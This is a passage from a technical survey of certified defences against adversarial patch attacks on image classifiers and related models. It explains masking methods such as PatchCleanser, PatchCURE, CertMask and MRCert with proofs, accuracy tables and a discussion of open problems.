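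With $n = 224$, $p = 32$ and $k = 6$, the step is 33 and the masks are 64 pixels wide. They start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last mask is moved back so that it ends at the edge of the image. A patch that starts at pixel 32 just fits inside the first mask, and one that starts at 33 fits inside the second. Six positions along each axis give 36 masks, each hiding 8% of the image to cover a patch that takes up 2%.

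The program then works as follows:

1. Run the network on the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, note the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label, keep it in place, and add every mask in the set as a second one.
3. If all the predictions with a second mask match the label from the first mask alone, return that label.
4. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

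Suppose a sticker makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit whenever any of the sticker is visible, and only one mask hides all of it. In the first round, the network labels 35 of the masked images "speed limit" and one "stop". In the second round, the program keeps the mask that gave "stop" and adds a second mask. The sticker stays hidden wherever the second mask is placed, so every label is "stop". The program therefore returns "stop", whereas a majority vote over the first round would have returned "speed limit".

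The certificate requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Besides the 36 single masks, there are $36 \times 35 / 2 = 630$ pairs to check, so certifying an image takes 666 runs of the network. If all 666 answers are right, the program can't return a wrong label for any patched version:

- In step 1, the mask that hides the patch gives the right label, so the masks can't all agree on a wrong one.
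- In step 3, a mask with a wrong label must leave some of the patch visible. One of the second masks hides the patch, and the right answer there breaks the agreement.
- In step 4, a wrong label could win only if the right label had been in the minority in the first round. But then the mask that hides the patch would have passed the test in step 3, and the program would already have returned the right label.

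The proof makes no assumption about how the network behaves when the patch is visible.

### Accuracy, speed and other shapes

On ImageNet with 32 × 32 patches, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer (ViT) had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. Without the defence, the ViT has a clean accuracy of 84.8%. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 81.6% and a certified accuracy of 53.0%. On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, the ViT version had a certified accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 60.0% for the best earlier method. The ViT version resizes the images to 224 × 224 and starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so some of that gain comes from a better network.

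Xiang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 ImageNet images. Under the stronger of their two attacks, PatchCleanser classified 69.9% of the images correctly, while its certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%. They designed the patches to fool the undefended network, so an attack aimed at PatchCleanser itself might narrow the gap.

Larger patches need larger masks. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for 64 × 64 patches and to 20.5% for 112 × 112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image. The guarantee also requires the defender to know an upper limit on the patch's size, although setting that limit cautiously high reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

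The mask set can also cover rectangles of any shape. A rectangle that covers at most 1% of a 224 × 224 image has at most 501 pixels and fits inside at least one of six shapes: 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5. A rectangle 10 pixels high, for example, can be at most 50 wide, so it fits inside the 12 × 83 shape. Xiang and colleagues put masks for all six shapes into one covering set. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against squares of the same area. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two separate 1% squares, where certification has to check sets of four masks. Masking therefore avoids much of the weakness of column votes, whose certificates fail for wide rectangles.

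PatchCleanser is slow. With 36 masks, it took an average of 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image, compared with 17 for the undefended ViT. With only four masks, each 128 pixels wide, it took 79 milliseconds and still had a clean accuracy of 82.7%, but its certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

A variant replaces the second round with pairwise comparisons. Each comparison applies the current candidate mask together with another mask that gave a different label. If the resulting label matches the other mask's label, the variant eliminates the candidate; otherwise, it eliminates the other mask. On a certified image, a mask that hides the patch is never eliminated. Each comparison removes one mask, so 36 masks need at most 71 classifier runs in total. Certified accuracy is the same, but clean accuracy is lower because a mask can be selected with less evidence.

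### Training the network for masked images

A certificate depends on the network's predictions under the worst pair of masks, so training on masked images helps. Xiang and colleagues used a standard technique called Cutout, blanking out two 128 × 128 squares at random places in each training image. This doubled the ResNet version's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 39.4% to 78.8%, but raised the ViT version's accuracy on ImageNet only from 59.4% to 62.1%.

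Random squares rarely match the pair of masks that raises the loss most, so Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, train on high-loss pairs. Trying every pair for each training image would take too long. Their Greedy Cutout instead finds the single mask with the highest loss, keeps it, and then finds the worst second mask. With 36 masks, this takes about 72 runs of the classifier per image instead of 666. A further version starts with nine larger masks, which keeps the computation close to that of a nine-mask search while retaining the higher accuracy of the 36 smaller ones. The training search can miss the worst pair, but certification still checks every pair.

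### PatchCURE: masking halfway through the network

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network for every mask. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits the network in two. The first part runs once on the unmasked image and has small receptive fields, as in some voting defences, so a patch corrupts only a small block of features. PatchCURE then masks the features instead of the pixels, and reruns only the second part for each mask. The proof is the same as for PatchCleanser, with corrupted features in place of the patch.

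For example, if each feature depends on one 16-pixel square, a 224-pixel image gives a 14 × 14 grid of features, and a 32-pixel patch can affect a 3 × 3 block of them. PatchCleanser's formula then gives 36 masks, each four features wide. If the second part accounts for a quarter of the network's computation, the first round takes 0.75 + 36 × 0.25 = 9.75 times as long as one ordinary run, instead of 36 times. If it accounts for 1%, the first round takes about 1.35 times as long.

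Moving the split earlier improves accuracy because more of the network can combine information from distant parts of the image, but it requires more computation. With the split at the start, PatchCURE becomes PatchCleanser. At the other extreme, Xiang and colleagues reduce the second part to little more than a weighted sum. Those versions run about as fast as an undefended ViT, and their certified accuracy on ImageNet is more than 18 points higher than that of earlier defences of similar speed.

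### CertMask and the masks that leave the patch visible

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose recovering the label in a single round. They place the masks so that exactly $k$ of them hide any given patch, with $k = 6$ in the main experiments. If all the predictions agree, the program returns that label. If they disagree, it returns the label that occurs exactly $k$ times, if there is one, and otherwise the most common label. In the AAAI conference version, published in March 2026, they report certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's, with the largest gain for a ViT on ImageNet with 2% patches (75.5% against 62.1%).

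Lyu and colleagues prove four theorems, which concern only whether the masks cover the patch. They show that six masks hide it, so if the network is right under every single mask, the right label occurs at least six times. The program returns that label only if the masks that leave the patch visible meet two more conditions, neither of which the paper proves. Those masks must either never give the right label or give it often enough to make it the most common one, and no wrong label may occur exactly six times.

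The first condition can easily fail. Their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks. Suppose a sticker on a stop sign no longer fools the classifier when a mask hides half of it. Then perhaps 30 masks give "stop" and the other 1,146 give "speed limit". No label occurs exactly six times, so the program returns "speed limit".

A better counting rule wouldn't solve the problem. If six neighbouring masks give "dog" and all the others give "cat", the image may show a dog with a patch that only those six masks hide, or a cat with a patch elsewhere that makes the network answer "dog" under those six masks. The network could classify both clean images correctly under every single mask, so any rule that uses only these predictions must be wrong in one of the two cases. PatchCleanser's second round distinguishes them by adding a second mask. If the patch is still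 visible under one of the six masks, a second mask that hides it changes the answer to "cat".

The 75.5% probably measures a weaker guarantee than recovery. Applying the same grid of masks six times gave the same certified accuracy as applying it once, 78.6% against 3% patches. This would be expected if the procedure checks only that every single-mask prediction is right. That check is enough to certify detection, because at least one mask always hides the patch and gives the right label. The predictions are therefore either all right or in disagreement, and disagreement can trigger an alarm. Xiang and colleagues had already reached 74.3% against 2% patches on ImageNet by applying the Minority Reports defence to a ViT.

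CertMask's claimed gain in speed is also doubtful. PatchCleanser needs 36 masks and at most 666 runs in this setting, fewer than CertMask's 1,176 runs, even though PatchCleanser's computation can grow with the square of the number of masks and CertMask's grows only in proportion to that number.

### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

Users also need certificates for images that may already carry a patch. The argument described earlier, that a second patch could undo the first, makes these possible. It comes from *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022). The paper's defence, Demasked Smoothing, can protect any network that labels every pixel, without retraining it. On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, it certified detection for 63% of pixels on average against a patch covering 1% of the image,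 and recovery for 46% against a patch covering 0.5%.

PatchCleanser's certificate can't be used in this way. Without the true label, the user can only test whether the network gives the same label without a mask and under every pair of masks. Suppose the clean image passes, and a patch then changes the network's label from "stop" to "speed limit". The mask that hides the patch restores "stop", so the predictions differ and the test fails. PatchCleanser still returns "stop", but the user has no proof that "stop" is right. Zhou and colleagues prove that this happens for every certified image on which a patch changes the base network's label.

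Their defence, MRCert, uses more masks and treats the two kinds of image differently. If the network's label stays the same under every pair of masks, the program returns it, and certifies it if it also stays the same under every set of three. Otherwise, the program looks for one mask after which adding any two more doesn't change the label. It returns that label, and certifies it if adding any three more doesn't change it either. The extra masks are needed because the certificate must hold even if an attacker adds a second patch. One mask hides the patch already there, another hides the second patch, and two more rule out a wrong label, as PatchCleanser's second round does. If no single mask works, the program tries pairs, but doesn't certify the result.

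Round-trip certification guarantees certificates for a clean image and all its patched versions. It requires the network to classify the image correctly under every set of four masks, and 36 masks give 58,905 such sets. MRCert applies its masks to PatchCURE's features, which reduces the computation in the later runs. It certified the whole ImageNet validation set in 34 hours on one graphics processor.

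Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16 × 16 patches, which cut the base network's accuracy to 14.6%. PatchCURE returned the right label for 67.6% of the patched images, and MRCert for 62.4%. But among the images where the patch had fooled the base network, MRCert returned and certified the right label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE did so for none. Zhou and colleagues write that PatchCURE "fails completely", meaning only that it issues no certificates for these images.

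### The defences compared

The table gives ImageNet accuracies in per cent against one square patch covering about 2% of the image. Only rows with the same base network are directly comparable. ViT-SRF is PatchCURE's modified ViT, which has small receptive fields.

| Base network | Defence | Guarantee | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | None | None | 84.8 | – |
| ViT | Minority Reports | Detection | about 84 | about 60 |
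| ViT | PatchCleanser | Recovery | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| ViT | PatchCleanser with multi-size Greedy Cutout | Recovery | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| ViT | CertMask | Recovery claimed, detection plausible | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| ViT-SRF | PatchCURE | Recovery | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| ViT-SRF | MRCert | Recovery, including for patched inputs | 81.3 | 39.5 |

The figures for Greedy Cutout come from Lyu and colleagues, who describe the conditions as identical to their own. If that is right, the special training raises certified accuracy by 2.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Minority Reports reached its 74.3% only by accepting more false alarms. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified no more images than PatchCleanser, which gives the stronger guarantee.

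MRCert certifies 14 points fewer clean images than PatchCURE, because the network must classify each image correctly under sets of three masks instead of two. Its round-trip certified accuracy is 15.6%. Column votes on the same base network reach 12.1%, and their clean accuracy is ten points lower. Against 16 × 16 patches, MRCert's round-trip certified accuracy is 38.7%.

The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of object. PatchCleanser certified every test image of some ImageNet classes, including hamsters, but only 4% of the images labelled "screen". It generally does better on large objects, since a mask 64 pixels wide can hide a small object completely.

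## Which parts of the occlusion problem are solved and which are open

Several methods can now certify an image classifier against rectangular occlusions, even on ImageNet. No method can yet verify a large network on its own against rectangles with arbitrary content. Nobody appears to have compared certified classifiers with adversarially trained ones using real stickers. The certificates also depend on assumptions about the attacker and the camera, some easier to relax than others. When a rectangle covers everything that distinguishes two classes, no defence can recover the label.

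### What "open" can mean

Certification against rectangular occlusions is no longer an open problem if "open" means that no method gives a guarantee. That was probably the case when Wu and colleagues wrote their ICLR 2020 paper, but Chiang and colleagues presented interval certificates at the same conference. Voting and masking have since raised certified accuracy a great deal.

Another possible meaning is that no method can verify an ordinary network of realistic size. PatchCleanser accepts such a network, but its certificate covers the masking procedure around the network. Published verifiers can certify the network alone against occlusions with arbitrary content only when the network is small. Memory is one obstacle. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB for YOLO, a widely used object detector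 with 640 × 640 colour inputs.

This version of the problem is open, but even a perfect verifier would produce few certificates, because small patches fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every ImageNet image.

The claim may also mean that no certified classifier has matched adversarial training against real stickers. No published study appears to compare a certified defence with DOA on physical attacks, and even Wu and colleagues only simulated their stickers on digital images. The nearest evidence comes from Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, who applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 GTSRB images with patches covering 2.4% of the pixels. Their mask-aware training blanks out a random pair of the defence's own masks in every training image, and chooses masks near the centre more often. These are their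 results for a ResNet-50, in per cent:

| Training | Defence | Clean | Certified | Under patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 99.2 | – | 76.6 |
| Ordinary | PatchCleanser | 96.1 | 4.8 | 74.6 |
| Mask-aware | None | 97.9 | – | 80.7 |
| Mask-aware | PatchCleanser | 93.7 | 60.0 | 85.7 |

The 85.7% is not comparable with DOA's accuracy on stop signs, and it may overstate accuracy under the worst patch. The attack tried only one random location per image and targeted the undefended network, so the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 60.0% to 85.7%. A direct test would require designing stickers against each defence, printing them and photographing them on real signs.

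### The rectangle's size

Masking defences need to know the patch size to choose their masks, and voting defences need it to decide how large a lead is safe, but a defender can't know the size of a patch the attacker hasn't made yet. In *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) regard this as an obvious defect of certified defences.

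The objection is weak for voting, because the classifier can count the votes first and then work out the largest patch that the lead can withstand. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the 25 to 7 vote is safe against any patch up to five pixels wide. The classifier can return that width with the label, and the user can decide whether it is enough. But with 19-pixel strips on a 224-pixel image, even a unanimous vote gives no certificate against a patch wider than 93 pixels.

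Masking does need an upper limit on the size in advance, and a cautious limit costs many certificates.

Yang and colleagues try to estimate the patch's size instead. They assume the patch covers at most a quarter of the image, and start with masks at least that large. If the label under some mask stays the same whichever second mask is added, they conclude the masks are big enough to hide the patch, shrink them and repeat. When no mask passes this test, the patch must be larger than the current masks and no larger than the previous ones. An existing defence then uses the estimate.

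The size estimate also assumes that the patch fools the classifier whenever any of its pixels is visible. An attacker can violate this assumption with a patch that stops working when half of it is covered. Masks smaller than the patch then restore the right label, the search continues, and the final estimate is too small. The search also needs to get the right label in its first step, with the largest masks, but once it has that label, the defence no longer needs the patch's size. The search therefore does not seem to add to what PatchCleanser can guarantee with a cautious limit on patch size.

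### Several stickers and other shapes

The stop-sign attack used several stickers, but most certificates allow only one rectangle. Masking can be extended to more patches, but each extra patch adds two masks to each set that has to be checked. With 36 masks, certifying against three patches requires checking about 1.9 million sets of six masks.

The area hidden by the masks is a more serious problem than the computation. Each 64×64-pixel mask hides 8% of a 224×224-pixel image, so four masks can hide about a third of it and six can hide about half. Smaller stickers allow smaller masks, as in PatchCleanser's test against two squares that each cover 1% of the image. With three or more stickers of a useful size, few images are likely to keep enough visible content to be classified correctly. If the stickers are close together, the defender can treat them as one larger patch.

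A certificate for a rectangle also covers other shapes that fit inside it, but it is of little use against long, thin shapes at an angle. A scratch one pixel wide from corner to corner covers only 0.4% of a 224 × 224 image, but the smallest rectangle around it is the whole image.

PatchCleanser's proof requires only that some mask hides all the altered pixels, so the masks can have any shape. To protect face recognition against adversarial glasses, a defender could use masks shaped like slightly thickened glasses frames, at each position where glasses might sit. The guarantee would cover only shapes that fit entirely under one of these masks, so an attacker could look for a shape that doesn't fit.

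### Changes outside the rectangle

Most patch certificates rely on the assumption, stated by Zhou and colleagues, that every image the defence receives is either clean or a clean image with altered pixels in one patch. But real photographs also contain shadows, blur and sensor noise.

Most real-world conditions, such as noise, blur and poor lighting, do not break the guarantee. If a camera photographs a sign with a sticker on it, the photograph it would have taken at the same moment without the sticker would have the same noise, blur and lighting, so the two differ only where the sticker is. If the photograph without the sticker qualifies for a certificate, the defence returns the right label for the real one. Bad conditions can reduce the share of photographs that qualify, so certified accuracy may be lower on a rainy night than on clear test images.

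The guarantee fails if the sticker changes pixels beyond its own edges. Blur can spread the sticker's colours over a few neighbouring pixels, which the defender can allow for by assuming a slightly larger rectangle. If blur reaches two pixels, a certificate for 36 × 36 patches covers a 32 × 32 sticker. But a bright sticker can also make the camera automatically darken the whole picture. A 10% reduction in brightness lowers a white pixel by about 25/255, three times the usual L-infinity radius for CIFAR-10.

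An attacker who can edit the file directly might combine a patch with faint noise everywhere else. Resistance to rectangles gives little protection against this, as the DOA face networks showed. PatchCleanser's proof extends to the combination. Suppose the network's answer under every pair of masks is correct and certified against noise of size $\varepsilon$. Then the noisy image without the patch is also classified correctly under every pair, so it passes PatchCleanser's test, and the defence recovers the correct label wherever the patch is placed.

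This extension needs 666 noise certificates per image instead of 666 predictions. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing, that would take about 20 hours for one ImageNet image. SortNet, which certifies a prediction from its margin alone, would need only one run per pair, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low even without masks.

### A moving camera

A car approaching a sign photographs it from continuously changing positions, and a certificate for one photograph does not cover the next. The defence can certify each photograph as it arrives if its certificates are valid for images that may already contain a patch. It is harder to certify in advance that no viewpoint within a range causes an error, because the range contains infinitely many images.

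Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, do this for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, optionally with changes in brightness and contrast. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the method to movements of the camera in three dimensions. If the scene is flat, like a traffic sign or a runway, the change of view is a homography, a mapping between two pictures of the same plane:

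$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\, t\, n^\top\right)K_0^{-1}.$$

The matrices $K_0$ and $K$ describe the camera's optics before and after the movement, $R$ and $t$ are its rotation and translation, and $n$ and $d$ give the direction and distance of the plane. For each pixel in the new view, the inverse of $H$ gives the place in the old image that it came from, and interpolation gives its value. As the camera turns, a pixel may go from black to white to grey, so its value is a complicated function of the angle. The verifier encloses that function as follows:

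1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles in the range.
2. Fit several straight lines that lie below the sampled values, and several that lie above them.
3. Use a limit on how fast the value can change to bound how far it could cross the lines between samples.
4. Move the lines outwards by that amount, and give the resulting bounds for all pixels to a network verifier.

Suppose a line meant as a lower bound lies 0.02 above the true value at two neighbouring samples 0.1° apart, and the gap can change by at most 0.5 per degree. Every point between the samples is within 0.05° of one of them, so the gap there is at most 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.045. Lowering the line by 0.045 therefore makes it a valid lower bound between the samples.

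Batten and colleagues settled up to 32% more verification cases than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Durand and colleagues report bounds that are up to 7% tighter than those from Batten's implementation and up to 89% faster to compute. They also found that some networks from the VNN-COMP benchmarks were systematically vulnerable to changes in perspective.

Neither method certifies against a sticker of unknown content. Durand and colleagues assume that nothing obstructs the view of the flat scene as the camera moves. A flat sticker on a sign would fit this assumption because it lies in the sign's plane and moves with it. Their method could therefore include one particular sticker as part of the original picture. If the sticker's content is unknown, each pixel's value depends on products of the unknown colours and the unknown viewpoint, and linear bounds work poorly for such products.

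Using masks could avoid the products. Suppose a verifier proved that the network labels the sign correctly under every pair of masks from every viewpoint in the range. PatchCleanser's proof would then apply to each view separately, as long as the sticker fitted inside the permitted rectangle in each one. This would require solving 666 geometric verification problems per image, and the network would have to be small enough for the verifier to handle.

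### When the rectangle hides the evidence

Some occlusions leave no correct answer to recover. These are an 8 and a 3 on a grid five pixels high and three wide, with a third picture that lies between them:

```
 8       3     between
###     ###     ###
# #       #       #
###     ###     ###
# #       #     # #
###     ###     ###
```

The 8 and the 3 differ in two pixels of the left column. An attacker who can cover a rectangle one pixel wide and three high can place it over the middle of that column and turn the 8 into an exact copy of the 3. A classifier must give the altered 8 and the genuine 3 the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong. No classifier certified against this attack can therefore be right about both digits. Letting the classifier raise an alarm doesn't help, because the altered 8 is identical to a clean 3.

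A one-pixel occlusion is enough to prevent recovery of the correct label when an 8 and a 3 differ in only two pixels, both filled in the 8 and blank in the 3. The attacker can produce the same picture by erasing the upper of these pixels in the 8 or by filling in the lower one in the 3. Any label for that picture is wrong in one of the two cases. An alarm does help here, because the picture is neither a clean 8 nor a clean 3.

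In general, if two images have different labels and differ only inside two permitted rectangles, no defence can guarantee recovery for both. If they differ only inside one such rectangle, no defence can guarantee detection either.

PatchCleanser has to test pairs of masks because two images that differ only inside a pair of masks become identical once both masks are applied. The test is no stricter than necessary if the masks are exactly as large as the rectangle, there is one at every position, and the network can distinguish blanked pixels from black ones. Under these conditions, for any finite set of images on which some defence could guarantee recovering the correct label, a suitable network would pass the test on every image in the set. In practice, PatchCleanser certifies fewer images because its masks are larger than the rectangle and its network is imperfect.

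Two real photographs almost never match exactly outside a pair of rectangles, so the strict limit rarely applies to a test set. A network could in principle tell two signs apart by specks in the background, but to work on new photographs, it needs evidence that a person would also recognise, and an occlusion can easily hide that evidence.

Traffic signs are often distinguished by a small symbol in the middle. Saxena and colleagues found that a small convolutional network with ordinary training misclassified about 3% of images when a mask was at the border, but between 50% and 59% under each of the four central masks. PatchCleanser certified none of 651 speed-limit signs with this network, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits.

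Mask-aware training raised the small network's certified accuracy over all signs from 1.7% to 53.5%. Most of the original failures therefore occurred because the network had not been trained with masks, rather than because the masks hid the evidence needed to classify the sign. Training can't help when a speed-limit sign's digits are completely hidden, and a car would then need another source of information, such as a map or an earlier photograph. Saxena and colleagues do not say how many speed-limit signs the retrained network certified.

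### Several labels in one image

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends PatchCleanser to multi-label classifiers, which have to name every class of object in an image. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision and applies PatchCleanser to each. One run of the network on a masked image gives the predictions for every class, so the extra labels add little computation.

PatchDEMUX gets lower bounds on precision and recall by counting every class without a certificate as an error. Precision is the share of reported classes that are present in the image, and recall is the share of present classes that the program reports.

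Counting each class separately can be too pessimistic when there is only one patch. Suppose none of the three classes has a certificate, but a patch can hide the dog or the bicycle only from the bottom left corner, and the people only from the top. Separate counting gives a guaranteed recall of zero. Since the patch can't be in both places, at least one class is still detected, and the guaranteed recall is one third. Jacob and colleagues therefore record the positions at which each class is vulnerable and look for the single position that causes the most errors.

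The evaluation used about 41,000 images from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 classes, and measured average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Patches covered up to 2% of the image.

| | Average precision on MS-COCO |
|---|---|
| No defence, clean images | 91.1% |
| PatchDEMUX, clean images | 85.3% |
| PatchDEMUX, certified, each class separately | 41.8% |
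| PatchDEMUX, certified, one patch position at a time | 44.9% |

Certified average precision was 56.0% on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes. Jacob and colleagues attribute part of the gap between clean and certified results to the many small objects in MS-COCO, which a mask can cover completely. Using 16 masks instead of 36 reduced performance by at most two points, so more computation would probably not close the gap. Certified average precision was close to zero against patches covering 32% of the image.

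### Object detectors

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a position. A patch can remove a box, add a false one or shift a correct one, so a certificate has to specify which of these errors it rules out. Jacob and colleagues note that certified robustness is harder to define for detection than for classification, although certified patch defences for detectors exist. DetectorGuard, from 2021, addresses patches that make an object disappear, and guarantees that it will raise an alarm but not that it will correct the list.

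Liu and colleagues also study disappearing objects, but with small changes to the whole image instead of patches. They include a step that earlier verifiers left out, in which YOLO discards overlapping boxes. For the unmodified detector, their method establishes with confidence at least $1 - \beta$ that a random perturbation from the permitted set leaves the object detected with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the first stage of the method needs about 2,400 samples.

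This guarantee is much weaker than the one from randomized smoothing, even though that one also has a failure probability. Even when the statement is true, up to 1% of the permitted perturbations may make the detector miss the object, and an attacker would search for those. The method suits random sensor noise better than adversarial patches, since the patches that fool a detector may be a tiny fraction of all possible patches.

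### Robots guided by vision and language

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts double masking to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a short series of robot movements. The attacker may alter any connected region that fits inside a square of known size, and may move it from one image to the next.

Masked images almost never lead to exactly the same movements, so CertVLA accepts small differences. It tries each mask in turn as the first mask, and compares the resulting movement with those obtained after adding every possible second mask. For first mask $i$ and second mask $j$, the score is

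$$z_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{Q_{ij} + \epsilon},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the difference between the two movements, $Q_{ij}$ is a typical difference for that pair of masks in attack-free runs, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every second mask gives a score of at most $\tau$, the robot carries out the movement from the first mask. One of the second masks hides the attack, so that movement must be close to one the model would have produced with the attack hidden.

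Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ from further attack-free runs. Each run's score is the lowest $\tau$ at which CertVLA would certify the whole run. With 99 runs and a permitted rejection rate of 10%, $\tau$ is the 90th smallest score. This limits how often CertVLA refuses to certify a run without an attack, but does not ensure that the tolerance is small enough for safety. If a pair of masks often hides the object that the robot should grasp, movements vary widely even without an attack, so $Q_{ij}$ is large and the certificate permits a large deviation. A certified run is sure to complete its task only if the robot would succeed when acting on attack-free images with two masks in place.
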